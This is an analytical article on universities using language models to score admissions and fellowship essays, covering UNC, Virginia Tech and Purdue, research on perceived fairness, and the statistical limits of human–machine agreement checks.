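But bias can still enter through the definition of a quality. The leadership model relied heavily on words such as "president", "leader" and "captain". An applicant who looks after three younger siblings may be leading people every day without a title, but a model trained on the raters' judgments will treat that as leadership only if the raters did.

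The choice of qualities can also be discriminatory. Lira and colleagues recall that Columbia University began to require a personal essay about a century ago, after admissions based mainly on tests had increased its share of Jewish students. The university judged the essays for "good character" and didn't have to explain its judgements, which made it easier to exclude qualified Jewish applicants. Separate scores for published qualities are harder to abuse in this way, but a university could still choose qualities that favour the applicants it already prefers.

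A model's scores may also depend on who wrote the text. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on students' argumentative essays. The model could often infer from an essay whether the student was a native English speaker. For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. GPT-4o was prompted to score the essays without being trained on ratings, so the result may not apply to RoBERTa.

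Lira and colleagues recommend using AI to augment human judgement rather than replace it. They argue that an algorithm looks for patterns and so misses exceptions, and that it can't decide which qualities a university should value. Co-author Sidney D'Mello told CU Boulder that no college was using the tools and that they should never replace admissions officers. He wanted such programs to explain their scores and flag the uncertain ones. Stephen Hutt, another co-author, suggested using the essays to find students who might need support in their first year. This seems a better use for such weak predictions than deciding whom to admit, as it did at Utrecht.

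### Essays from before AI writing tools

The results are hard to apply today because the applicants of 2008 and 2009 couldn't ask a chatbot for help and didn't know that a machine would ever score their essays. The models score an essay higher for mentioning a quality, so an applicant who knows the seven qualities can have a chatbot add a sentence about each. Lira and colleagues foresaw this, and expected applicants from advantaged backgrounds to be better at it. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) also raise the possibility that AI tools make applicants' writing more alike, which would make applicants harder for any reader to tell apart.

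AJ Alvero, who led the California study, reviewed the work for Chalkbeat's *How researchers see AI helping university admissions officers comb through college essays* (2023). He praised its attention to bias but asked whether universities that adopted such tools would track changes in students' language. A model trained on old essays may need fresh human ratings every few years, which would reduce the savings.

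The closest thing to a replication is *Using AI to Quantify Personal Qualities from College Applications* (DiMasi, 2025), a student project from Duckworth's own group. It applied the RoBERTa models, without retraining them, to 1,724 full-length essays of up to 650 words. These essays were longer than the ones the models were trained on and answered different questions, but the scores still correlated fairly well with human ratings, at 0.60 on average and between 0.47 and 0.73 for individual qualities.

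The gaps between groups were again small. Men scored lower on prosocial purpose (a correlation of −0.11), and applicants whose parents hadn't been to college scored lower on leadership (−0.07). The leadership gap is about 0.16 standard deviations, which is minor but in the direction critics of essays would expect. The sample was unusual, since everyone had taken courses from the National Education Equity Lab and 71% were the first in their families to apply to college. DiMasi also had no data on how the applicants later did, so the evidence for a link to graduation still comes from the 2008–09 applications.

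Georgetown University's *Creativity in Admissions* describes a project by other researchers that scores essays for creativity, using a collection of more than 450,000 applications. One method measures how much the ideas in an essay differ in meaning. The project's scores correlated strongly with experts' ratings, and the team has tested whether the scores predict grades, graduation and careers.

Newer language models might extract more information from an essay than RoBERTa did, but there is some evidence against a large improvement. Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, reanalysed the California essays with newer methods, which didn't meaningfully outperform the original topics and word counts. That analysis concerned applicants' characteristics, such as income and SAT scores, rather than their personal qualities. Recognising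 perseverance in a story about a warehouse job may depend more on understanding the text, which newer models do much better.

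## Chapel Hill: machine scoring and applicants' trust

No college was using Lira and colleagues' tools, but the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) had been scoring applicants' essays by machine since 2019. Most people learned of this in January 2025, when the student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, published *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025). The program scored how well applicants wrote rather than why they wanted to attend, and the university said staff still read every essay. Many applicants and parents were still angry, which raises the question of what kind of machine reading applicants will accept.

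### What the program was for

The program is called Project Essay Grade, and Measurement Incorporated, a company in nearby Durham, supplies it. The Daily Tar Heel obtained the contract documents for a later article, *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). In February 2018 the company ran a pilot on essays that the admissions office had already scored, and a second pilot followed in March 2019. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrollment, said the program was trained on scores from the office's strongest evaluators. In early 2025 UNC was still using the 2019 version, which gave each essay a single score from 1 to 4. The company received the essays without identifying information.

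UNC budgeted up to almost $200,000 for the program over the whole period, including up to $53,000 for the 2024–25 admissions cycle. It had received just over 73,000 applications the year before, so at a similar volume the program would cost at most about 73 cents per application.

The admissions office told readers in its 2022–23 guidelines that the score reflected word choice, sentence structure and variety, vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and length, among other things. It added that reading the essays in full would give a more accurate sense of a student's writing. Readers could override a score they disagreed with.

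University staff gave different accounts of the program's purpose. Feldman said it freed evaluators to concentrate on content and made the scoring of writing more consistent. The press office said it gave reviewers an extra data point to validate their own scoring. But if readers stop judging grammar because the machine does it, they have no grammar score of their own to check against the machine's.

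Staff presentations from 6 January 2023 suggest a third use. The office needed to move 175 international applicants into the admitted group, 700 North Carolina residents out of it, and another 450 residents from the waitlist to rejection. According to the presentations, readers were to consider the essay score, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when reversing decisions. Feldman said that the office didn't use the score to cut applicants in a first round, and that she didn't think any decision would depend on it alone. That may well be true, but the score could still have made the difference in some of these 1,325 decisions, because applicants near the borderline tend to be similar in other ways.

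### How a program scores style

The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025) summarises an explanation of the program by Corey Palermo, the company's chief strategy officer. The program measures characteristics of essays that people have already scored, learns how those characteristics relate to the scores, and uses the pattern to predict what score a person would give a new essay. Palermo explained that the program doesn't read an essay as a person would, and compared its method to the way Netflix uses viewing habits to make recommendations.

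A made-up rule with only three measurements shows the principle:

$$\text{score} = 1 + 0.002 \times \text{words} + 0.04 \times \text{percentage of long words} - 0.1 \times \text{language errors}$$

A 600-word essay with 25% long words and two errors scores 1 + 1.2 + 1 − 0.2 = 3. With eight errors it would score 2.4. Suppose the applicant writes that she wants to be a nurse because she looked after her grandfather. If she replaced this with an invented story of the same length, with as many long words and errors, the essay would still score 3. A real program takes many more measurements, but measurements of vocabulary and grammar can't show whether an applicant has reasons for applying or whether they are sincere.

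In the California study described earlier, style was linked to applicants' household income, so a program that rewards polished style may reward family income too. This could happen even if the program's scores are generally more consistent than human ones, as Feldman said they were.

### What applicants knew

Before the newspaper's report, some students had learned of the scoring by requesting their admissions files, which a federal privacy law entitles them to see. Aidan Hunt, who did this in 2020, said a staff member told him that a computer scored the essays but that the score wasn't very important. Applicants UNC rejected had no such right, because the law covers only people who have attended the university.

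When reporters asked how the program worked and how much it influenced decisions, the press office didn't answer, but said that AI made no admissions decisions. It also told The Daily Tar Heel that there was "no legal obligation to require and/or read essays", although UNC officially rated the essay "very important" to an application.

Anika Singh, a high-school senior, learned about the program only after UNC had accepted her. She told The Daily Tar Heel that she had mixed feelings about her acceptance and wished the university had been more open, but thought the tool could be useful if the university used it fairly. In *After mass AI college-cheating freakout*, Gecker (2025) reports a barrage of negative feedback from applicants, parents and students. Nobody seems to have counted the complaints, and people who complain may not be typical of applicants.

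UNC then updated its website. In the passage Gecker quotes, the university says that it uses AI programs "to provide data points" about applicants' Common App essays and school transcripts, and that trained human evaluators assess every application comprehensively. The Mix's *AI and education* (2025), from a student journalism project at UNC, paraphrases another explanation on the site, that AI assesses style and grammar so that staff can focus on content. The passage Gecker quotes shows that UNC also analyses transcripts by machine, but an applicant who read only that passage wouldn't know that the essay gets a score or what the score measures.

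The ReMarker, a high-school newspaper, reported that software called Slate AI graded UNC applicants' essays and also scored the applicants on their academic programme, extracurricular activities and personal qualities. The Daily Tar Heel instead reported that Project Essay Grade scored the essays, staff viewed those scores on a platform called Slate, and the other scores came from the admissions office.

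Some of the anger was about a double standard. GH Falcon's *AI is on the rise in college admission review processes*, from another high-school newspaper, describes students who hear constant warnings about AI's mistakes and then discover that colleges use it to read their applications. It also describes applicants who have chatbots grade their drafts to try to learn what the colleges' machines score highly.

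*High School Students' Views of AI in the College Application Process* (Schiel, 2026) reports a survey by the testing company ACT of students who had registered for its June 2025 test. Of those who answered the question, 70% at least slightly agreed that AI gives some students an unfair advantage in the application process. However, the survey was about applicants' use of AI, and ACT didn't ask about colleges that use it to score essays. The 4,903 respondents were only 6.1% of those invited, and 85% of them reported grades of A− or better, compared with 75% of the students invited. Only about 5% of the invited students had already applied to a college. ACT also has an interest in the subject, since it sells a test that competes with essays for admissions officers' attention.

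### Do people think machines are fairer?

The much-cited study *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions* (2020) seems to show that students prefer an algorithm to a human committee. Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 304 students at a large German university in June 2019. The students first read how human committees decide who gets a place, then read that AI could analyse all the applicants' data and recommend whom to admit. They rated the algorithm slightly higher than the committee on whether the selection was fair, and much higher on whether the procedure was unbiased.

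This was a survey rather than a randomised experiment. Every student rated both methods, which encourages them to contrast the two, and all of them read about the committee first. The survey measured each kind of fairness by agreement with a single sentence. For the procedure, this was "The procedure is unbiased", which a person can agree with while thinking that the procedure misses most of what matters. Grades decide most places on courses with restricted admission in Germany, so the students may have pictured a machine that ranks grades rather than one that reads letters.

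Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, found the opposite in five experiments on decisions about employees. They randomly assigned people to read about a decision by either managers or an algorithm, so nobody compared the two directly. In the first experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workers. Those who read about an algorithm rated the decision less fair than those who read about managers. They also thought it took more factors into account but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

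Another of the experiments comes closer to a motivation letter. In it, 197 undergraduates read a scenario in which employees recorded a video explaining their achievements and difficulties and putting their sales figures in context. Some read that a manager would consider both the video and the figures, and others read that an algorithm would. Those who read about the algorithm agreed more strongly with statements such as "this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number", and thought the algorithm would be worse at putting the facts in context.

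Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in real classrooms in a newer experiment, reported in *AI-Based Decision Making*. They studied 329 students in 39 courses at a German university who were waiting to hear which topic they would work on. Students in some courses were told that their lecturer had allocated the topics, and students in others that an AI had, though the same simple algorithm was used in every course. The label made no detectable difference to how fair students thought the process was. The data were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one.

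The table gives the average fairness ratings from these studies. Higher numbers mean fairer.

| Study | Participants | Decision | Human | Machine | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcinkowski and colleagues, "unbiased" | 304 students | University admission | 2.36 | 4.16 | 1–5 |
| Marcinkowski and colleagues, "fair" | The same students | University admission | 2.97 | 3.42 | 1–5 |
| Newman and colleagues | 199 online participants | Promotions and layoffs | 4.92 | 4.21 | 1–7 |
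| Newman and colleagues | 1,654 university employees | Pay, promotions and layoffs | 3.52 | 3.35 | 1–7 |
| Newman and colleagues | 197 undergraduates | Performance review with video | 4.35 | 3.87 | 1–7 |
| Esch and colleagues | 329 students | Course topics | 3.78 | 3.71 | 1–5 |

The penalty for using an algorithm was smallest in Newman and colleagues' largest experiment, in which university employees read about a new policy that might affect them. What the process measured mattered more than whether it used an algorithm. Employees rated a process that used numbers such as hours worked at 3.30 and one that used qualities such as leadership at 3.58, regardless of whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

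These results are easier to reconcile if people judge a machine by the task it is given. A review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), similarly found that people's preferences depend heavily on context. Matching students to topics from a ranked list is mechanical, and admission by grades largely is too. Judging an employee's leadership or an applicant's motivation letter seems to require understanding the person. Newman and colleagues' results are therefore probably the better guide to how applicants would react to machine scoring of their letters, even though Marcinkowski and colleagues asked about universities.

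None of the participants in these studies had a letter scored by a machine, though. The German survey and the workplace experiments also predate the language models that applicants now use every day. People who have received detailed feedback on their writing from a chatbot may be less likely to believe that a machine can only count things, but they may also have seen it produce false claims.

The topic experiment raises another difficulty in measuring trust. Students' fairness ratings were strongly associated with how favourable they thought their topic was. They judged the topic's favourability after the allocation, so annoyance with the process could also have lowered their opinion of the topic. But if people mostly call a process fair when it gives them what they want, a university that rejects most of its applicants will get poor ratings whether people or machines read the letters. It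 would learn more by asking applicants before they know the result.

### Disclosure, human readers, explanations and appeals

Universities can try to earn applicants' trust by telling them that a machine scores their letters, keeping a person in charge, explaining how the scoring works, or letting applicants challenge the result. The evidence that these measures work is uneven.

The evidence on disclosure is mostly anecdotal. The reaction at UNC suggests that people resent finding out from a newspaper, but nobody knows how applicants would have reacted if the university had announced the program in 2019. Virginia Tech announced an essay-scoring program in 2025, and its vice provost for enrollment told Gecker that several interested colleges were waiting to see how people reacted. The National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section on AI to its ethics guide the same year,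 urging colleges to use AI in a way that fits values such as transparency. Disclosure is worth having even if it does nothing for trust, because applicants can't object to a system they don't know exists.

Reassurance seems to help less. In the topic experiment, lecturers told students in some courses that the allocation process was fair, and this had no detectable effect on ratings either. A university that tells applicants its program is fair without giving evidence shouldn't expect much from the statement.

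The evidence is best for keeping a person in charge. In one of Newman and colleagues' experiments, 189 people read about a company that was setting bonuses in one of four ways:

- an algorithm decided alone
- an algorithm decided, and staff could adjust the result by up to 10%
- staff decided, and could consult an algorithm
- staff decided alone

Participants rated the two staff-led processes about half a standard deviation fairer than the two algorithm-led ones. Letting staff make a small correction did little to improve the algorithm's rating. This suggests that applicants would object less if a reader decided after consulting a machine than if a machine ranked them and a reader could adjust the ranking only slightly.

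Admissions staff make a similar distinction. *The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) reports a February 2025 survey in which the testing company ETS asked members of an association for graduate admissions professionals to rate uses of AI from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). 140 people answered this question. Using AI for a first evaluation followed by a human one averaged 2.89, and using it to evaluate written material such as personal statements averaged 2.55. Using it to decide an application's quality without further human evaluation averaged 1.54.

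Yet UNC's arrangement was close to the one that participants in the bonus experiment preferred. Its staff read the essays, made the decisions and could overrule the score, but people were still angry. They may have been reacting to the secrecy, the double standard or headlines that didn't mention the human readers. So a human reader may be necessary for applicants' trust but not sufficient. At North Carolina State University, AI summarises key data from the application and transcript while a person reads the essay, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges in the application admission process*. The essay seems the most personal part of the application, but no experiment has tested whether applicants prefer this arrangement.

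In tests, explaining how an algorithm judges people has done little to improve their opinion of it. In Newman and colleagues' last experiment, 213 undergraduates prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to job opportunities. Half were told what the evaluator would look for, such as insightful ideas, professional vocabulary and tone of voice. They were also told that facial expressions and other non-verbal cues would count for half of the score. These details made a human evaluator seem fairer but had no such effect for an algorithm, perhaps because non-verbal cues might seem a strange thing to leave to a machine. Explaining a more sensible system could work better. But Esch and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of grading in which students distrusted an algorithm when their grades were lower than they expected, and detailed information about how it worked didn't restore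 their trust.

Those explanations described the system in general. A rejected applicant might care more about why her own letter scored 2 and what would have earned it a 3, but none of these experiments tested that kind of explanation.

None of the studies tested a right of appeal either. Marcinkowski and colleagues list being able to reverse a decision as one of six standard elements of a fair procedure. They recommend that universities give students ways to criticise an algorithmic system, which is a reasonable inference from research on human decisions. At UNC, readers could override a score, but applicants who didn't know about the score couldn't ask them to. In some places, applicants have a legal right to an explanation or to human review, whether or not it increases their trust.

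A university may also overestimate the risk of losing applicants. Marcinkowski and colleagues told the German students to imagine that an algorithm had rejected their application, then asked whether they would avoid such universities or protest. On a five-point scale, the average answer was 2.75 for avoidance and 2.62 for protest, both slightly below the midpoint. Students who thought the algorithm was biased were somewhat more inclined to go elsewhere, but the full statistical model explained only 4.4% of the variation in how inclined students were to do so. The rejection was imaginary, and people might act quite differently after a real one.

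### Why trust is a poor test of a system

Applicants' trust in a system is different from its trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. Marcinkowski and colleagues similarly distinguish perceived from factual fairness, and argue that a university needs both. People's fear of a system can drive them away even if it is fair, and a popular system can still be illegal.

Applicants can't easily tell a fair program from a biased one, because each sees only their own result. Women and minority applicants to St George's had no way to know that the program was marking them down. If the school had surveyed its applicants, they might have praised the computer for treating everyone alike.

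People can also reject a system that works well. Newman and colleagues report that Google's staff-analysis department proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion decisions. Managers could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the engineers rejected them. The engineers may have had good reasons, such as wanting a colleague to take responsibility for the decision, but their refusal was not evidence that the algorithms made worse choices.

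So applicants' satisfaction or anger doesn't show whether a university's machine reader is sound. The useful evidence concerns the scores' reliability, predictive validity and fairness. If a university published that evidence, it would give applicants a better reason for trust than a general assurance about human evaluators.

It would also need staff who can act on them. In the ETS survey, 90% of the 125 people who answered a question about bias in AI had at least some idea of what it was, but only 23% (29 people) felt confident enough to use that understanding in their decisions. The exact figure means little, because respondents rated their own knowledge and were a small share of the association's 1,207 members. They may also have been more interested in AI than their colleagues, in which case the true share could be lower. But the survey dates from early 2025, and staff may have learned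 a good deal since then.

The safeguard people trust most, a human reader in charge, depends on what that reader can notice. A reader who thinks an essay deserves better than a 2 can override the score. But if the program marks every applicant from a certain kind of school slightly too low, a reader who sees one file at a time will probably never find out.

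## Virginia Tech: one of two human readers replaced

Virginia Tech, a public university in Blacksburg, Virginia, announced in July 2025 that a machine would replace one of the two human readers of each essay, starting with the admissions cycle that opened on 1 August. Chapel Hill's program, by contrast, scored the style of essays that staff were reading anyway.

Until then, two people scored each of an applicant's four short essays on a 12-point scale, and a third person read an essay if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and a language model score each essay, and a second person reads it if those scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff still make all final decisions. They consider the essays alongside grades, course difficulty, intended major and any test scores the applicant submits, according to the university's Common App page.

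Virginia Tech's essay form, the *Ut Prosim Profile*, takes its name from the university's motto, which means "That I May Serve". Applicants get up to 120 words per answer, and one question asks how they contribute to a community that matters to them. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, explained the form's purpose in *Colleges Are Using AI To Read Your Application* (2026), an article in a student newspaper at the Illinois Mathematics and Science Academy. He said the university looks for how well "students set goals, pursue goals, and achieve goals". Goal pursuit is hard to score, and in the study by Lira and colleagues it was the quality pairs of admissions officers agreed on least.

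Louis Hickman, a psychologist and one of Lira's co-authors, leads the Virginia Tech research team. The team spent three years on the system, which started with one language model and now uses three. Espinoza told IMSA that the system was trained on hundreds of thousands of essays from the previous seven admissions cycles.

### How much reading the machine saves

Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, or about 230,500 essays. Gecker reports that a human reader spends an average of two minutes on each. One human pass through the essays therefore takes

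$$\frac{57{,}622 \times 4 \times 2}{60} \approx 7{,}700 \text{ hours,}$$

or about 38 hours for each of the university's 200 readers. Two minutes is also the median time British admissions staff spend on a whole personal statement, which can be several times as long as one of these answers. So the machine replaced a fairly careful reading.

The machine can scan 250,000 essays in under an hour, and Espinoza told Gecker that it would save "at least 8,000 hours", slightly more than people would need to read every essay once. The estimate seems to include the whole second reading, without subtracting the time people spend on essays that go back to them under the new threshold.

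An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the differences between two scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of two points, whether the second scorer is a person or a machine. About 5% of essays then have a gap of more than four points, and 32% have a gap of more than two. Under the old system, each essay needed 2 + 0.05 = 2.05 human readings on average. Under the new one, it needs 1 + 0.32 = 1.32. The university saves about 5,600 hours, or 36% of its human reading time. (If scores come only in whole points, a gap of more than two means at least three, and the share sent to a second person falls to about 21%.)

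The saving depends on how closely the machine's scores match the first reader's. The table leaves the old system as it was in the example and changes only the spread of the differences between their scores.

| Standard deviation of the gaps, in points | Essays sent to a second person | Human readings per essay | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5% | 1.05 | 7,700 |
| 1.41 | 16% | 1.16 | 6,800 |
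| 2.00 | 32% | 1.32 | 5,600 |
| 3.00 | 50% | 1.50 | 4,200 |

A machine that made no errors would be in the second row. If two readers' scores differ with a standard deviation of 2, and each reader contributes equally and independently to the gap, then each reader's own error has a standard deviation of 2/√2, or 1.41. The machine's scores would still differ from the reader's with a standard deviation of 1.41. To get to the first row, the machine would have to share some of the reader's errors or influence the reader's scores.

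This makes Espinoza's explanation of the two-point threshold puzzling. He told IMSA that the university wanted to make sure the machine disagreed with a person no more often than two people disagree with each other. Lowering a threshold doesn't make two scorers agree more, and it sends more essays to another reader. Perhaps he meant that person and machine differ by more than two points about as rarely as two people used to differ by more than four. Under the assumptions above, even a perfect machine couldn't achieve that with independent readers. Real gaps may not follow a bell curve, but if the university did find such close agreement, it should check what produced it.

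### What the threshold catches

The check works well on mistakes that only one scorer makes. In the example, a single reader's score has a typical error of 1.41 points, and the average of two readers' scores has a typical error of 1.00. If the machine is as accurate as a human reader and its errors are independent of the reader's, the reader's score alone has a typical error of about 1.14 on essays where the two scores differ by no more than two points. The university could therefore drop the second reader for these essays and lose only a little precision.

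This check is much less effective if the machine is poor. If a machine gave every essay a 6, and the human scores followed a bell curve around 6 with a standard deviation of two points, the gaps between them would have exactly the same spread as in the example. The machine would "confirm" 68% of the human scores and send the other 32% to a second person, even though its own scores didn't depend on the essays at all. Every human score from 4 to 8 would pass, including those that should have been a 10. The share of essays sent to a second person is therefore not enough to show that the machine is any good.

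Real language models can have a milder version of this fault. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 student essays, scored on a six-point scale, without training them on human scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. On a scale from 0 to 12, the equivalent gap for the best essays would be nearly five points. A machine like this would send most of the best essays to a second person and let middling ones through almost unchecked. Virginia Tech's system has learned from past essays, so it may make this error much less.

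No threshold can catch an error that person and machine share. Let *q* be the score an essay deserves, *b* an error that both make, and *e* each scorer's own error. The gap between them is

$$(q + b + e_{\text{person}}) - (q + b + e_{\text{machine}}) = e_{\text{person}} - e_{\text{machine}}.$$

The shared error *b* cancels out, however large it is. Take an essay that deserves an 8:

| What goes wrong | Person | Machine | Gap | Does a second person read it? |
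|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is tired | 5 | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| The machine misses an unusual example | 8 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Both mark down plain English | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |

Two human readers can both dislike plain English, so the old system had the same weakness. But a machine trained on an office's past scores is especially likely to reproduce that office's preferences. It also applies the same rule to every application, as the St George's program did. If it marks down an applicant's way of writing, it can do so in all four essays, and averaging the four scores won't remove the error.

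Using three models does not solve the problem either, unless they make different mistakes. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, each model rarely disagreed strongly with human raters, but the large disagreements tended to occur on the same essays. Both the models and the raters also tended to give longer essays higher scores. When the researchers controlled for length, the median correlation between model and human scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36. Virginia Tech's 120-word limit leaves less room for a bias towards length, but it does not limit a bias towards polished phrasing.

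Close agreement with human readers doesn't rule out bias either. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares language models with human reviewers on 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Converted to a 12-point range, the best model's scores were on average about 1.4 points from the mean of the other reviewers' scores, compared with 2.0 for a typical human reviewer. The researchers caution that a model with such close agreement could still be systematically biased about language.

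A university can find some of the missed errors by having a second person score a random sample of essays, whatever the gap between the first two scores. At Virginia Tech, a 5% sample would take about 380 hours. The second person's scores would show whether the machine lets through essays on which two people would have disagreed, though they wouldn't reveal a prejudice that all the readers share.

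### Does the machine only confirm scores?

Virginia Tech's *FAQs* describe the model as "designed to confirm, not replace, the human reader's score". This is partly fair, since a person still scores every essay and the machine can't admit or reject anyone. But the machine has replaced the second human reader, who also gave a score, for every essay below the threshold. It also helps decide which essays get another human reading, a decision that used to depend on two people.

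The university doesn't explain in the announcement or the FAQs how it combines the scores, so it's unclear what "confirm" means in practice. Suppose a person gives an essay 7 and the machine gives it 9. If the person's score stands, the machine has only confirmed it, and the result depends on one human judgement instead of two, as it did before. If the university averages the scores, the essay gets an 8, and the machine has changed the result. The university also doesn't explain how it decides the final score when a second person reads the essay.

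Virginia Tech doesn't state in either document whether the reader scores the essay before seeing the machine's score. A reader who sees the machine's score first may give a score closer to it. Suppose readers in the example move their scores halfway to the machine's. Every gap halves, so only essays whose scores would have differed by more than four points still differ by more than two. The share sent to a second person falls from 32% to 5%, and the saving rises from 5,600 hours to 7,700. The machine would look more accurate and more efficient even though it hadn't improved.

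Nobody has shown that seeing the machine's score sways readers at Virginia Tech. The experiment described earlier, at another selective university, found no clear effect of displayed scores on admissions decisions, but it tested decisions about whole applications. A two-minute judgement of a 120-word answer may be easier to sway. Hiding the machine's score until the reader has entered one would prevent the problem and cost almost nothing. Readers should also not be able to change their score afterwards just to bring it within two points of the machine's.

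### The first cycle

Applicants did hear sooner. In an earlier cycle, Virginia Tech told early applicants to expect a decision by late February. Its *First Round of Early Action Admission Offers FAQs* attributed the wait partly to the time needed to read the essays. For 2025–26, Espinoza expected to send decisions in late January. He told IMSA in an interview published in March 2026 that they had gone out over a month earlier than usual.

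Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) attributes faster college decisions to AI and names Virginia Tech as one of the colleges using it. But Virginia Tech had also moved its early deadline from 15 November to 1 November. If decisions came 31 days earlier, the deadline change could account for 14 of those days, so applicants' waits would have shortened by only about 17 days. AI probably accounts for some of that reduction, since the essays had been a bottleneck.

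The IMSA article also gives the time saved as 8,000 hours. Espinoza forecast the same figure before the first decisions went out, so it may not be a measurement.

Espinoza told IMSA that the university would report its findings to the public, and that they would influence whether it kept the tool. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public report of the results, and no clear public confirmation that the system was in use for 2026–27. Virginia Tech has been more open than Chapel Hill was about using a machine at all. It also states that its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but it gives no figures in the announcement or the FAQs. The main ones that appear to remain unpublished are:

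- how closely the machine's scores match those of people who haven't seen them, for each question and for weak, middling and strong essays
- how often two people differed by more than two and by more than four points on the same essays
- the share of essays that went to a second person in 2025–26, and whether that person usually sided with the first reader or the machine
- average scores and scoring errors by sex, race, first language and type of school
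- whether the change affected which applicants got in
- whether the essay scores predict grades or dropout once the university takes school grades into account.

Errors by first language are especially important to check. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, the test of GPT-4o described earlier, a writer's first language was significantly related to the model's scoring errors in five sets of essays. Virginia Tech's model may do better, but its average accuracy across all applicants wouldn't show whether it does.

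Much of this analysis can be done before students graduate. Lira and colleagues published how closely their models agreed with human raters on each quality, along with comparisons between groups of applicants. Virginia Tech has seven cycles of essays that people scored before it introduced the machine, so its researchers could publish the same comparisons without releasing any applicant's essay.

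## Purdue: a language model in place of the grading team

Purdue University used a language model for all the first readings for the 2026 intake of its Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship (SURF), whereas at Virginia Tech a person still scores every essay. Aggarwal and colleagues, who built the Purdue system, have published its rubric, instructions and costs, in the fullest account so far of a model replacing human first readers. SURF is a summer research programme, so a rejected applicant loses a research placement, not a place on a degree. But its statements of purpose cover much the same topics as a motivation letter: why the applicant is interested in research, why they chose this programme and what they want to do afterwards.

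### How the scoring worked

About 3,000 students applied. The office first removed applicants who didn't meet fixed conditions, such as a grade point average of at least 3.2, an interest in graduate school and a statement of at least 450 words. About 1,200 remained.

The model scored each of their statements from 0 to 3 on six qualities, for a maximum of 18. Two concerned passion (motivation for research, and initiative), two clarity of purpose (understanding of the programme, and fit with career plans), and two resilience (learning from challenges, and solving problems).

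The systems in Virginia and Pennsylvania learned from essays that people had already scored. Purdue's staff instead sent a general-purpose model a request containing the rubric, some scored examples and one applicant's statement, and the model returned scores. Unlike fine-tuning, this leaves the numbers inside the model unchanged. A programme can therefore start without an archive of scored letters, and anyone can read the instructions it gives the model. But another model may apply the same instructions differently, so they don't fully determine the scores.

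The examples came from the programme coordinator, who scored about three statements at each of the high, medium and low levels. Staff compared the model's scores for these statements with the coordinator's, revised the instructions and tried again until the scores matched. For each quality, the model also had to write a rationale with points for and against the score, supported by quotations from the statement.

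GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's latest model, then scored all 1,200 statements overnight. The scoring took 4.6 hours, or about 14 seconds per statement, and cost $25, or about two cents per statement.

### From "contagious enthusiasm" to observable criteria

Purdue staff wrote the 2024 rubric for human graders, who were to look for qualities such as "contagious enthusiasm". Aggarwal and colleagues found that the model scored more consistently when each rubric level described something a reader could point to in the text. The table paraphrases both versions of the line on motivation for research.

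| Score | 2024 rubric | 2026 rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clear sign of what sparked the interest or why it continues | The same |
| 1 | Sporadic or superficial interest | Mentions an interest in science or a motivation to continue, but not both |
| 2 | Describes how the interest began and what motivates them now | Mentions both |
| 3 | Thorough and passionate, with "contagious enthusiasm" | Discusses both, with "clear enthusiasm" and personal experiences |

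Suppose an applicant writes that she has liked chemistry since school and wants to continue because better batteries would help the climate. Under the old rubric, one grader might call this superficial and give it a 1, while another might give it a 2. Under the new rubric it gets a 2, because it mentions both an interest and a reason to continue. The top level is still partly subjective, since "clear enthusiasm" isn't much easier to observe than contagious enthusiasm.

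The new wording also lets an applicant earn two of the three points for motivation with one dutiful sentence, whether or not the applicant means it.

The rewrite dropped some of the old rubric's allowances for context. Under the 2024 version, graders scoring initiative were to consider what an applicant's college offered, and a self-driven project with one professor at a small liberal arts college could earn a 3. The 2026 version reserves the 3 for applicants who seek opportunities outside their institution. Read literally, it would give the same project a 1, or perhaps a 2 if the student had found the professor by networking. The coordinator may have compensated for this later, but the score itself now favours students who can travel or who know that outside programmes exist.

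The requirement for the top score in learning from challenges also changed. In 2024 an applicant could earn that score by reflecting on an exceptionally difficult situation. The 2026 rubric asks for a prolonged personal challenge "due to societal issues", so an applicant who kept studying through a long illness might not qualify. A human grader would probably make an exception, but a model that follows its instructions closely is less likely to.

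### Where the models disagreed

Staff also ran the 1,200 statements through two other OpenAI models, the older GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-5-mini. For each statement, they subtracted the lowest of the three total scores from the highest. The average gap was about two points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or more out of 18, and four points or more for those it scored below 10.

This partly reflects the choice of models. GPT-4o tended to be lenient or inconsistent with weak statements, and staff had judged GPT-5-mini inadequate for the task. Grouping the statements by GPT-5.2's scores may also exaggerate the pattern, because any statement that GPT-5.2 marked too harshly falls into the low group, where the more lenient GPT-4o is likely to give a different score.

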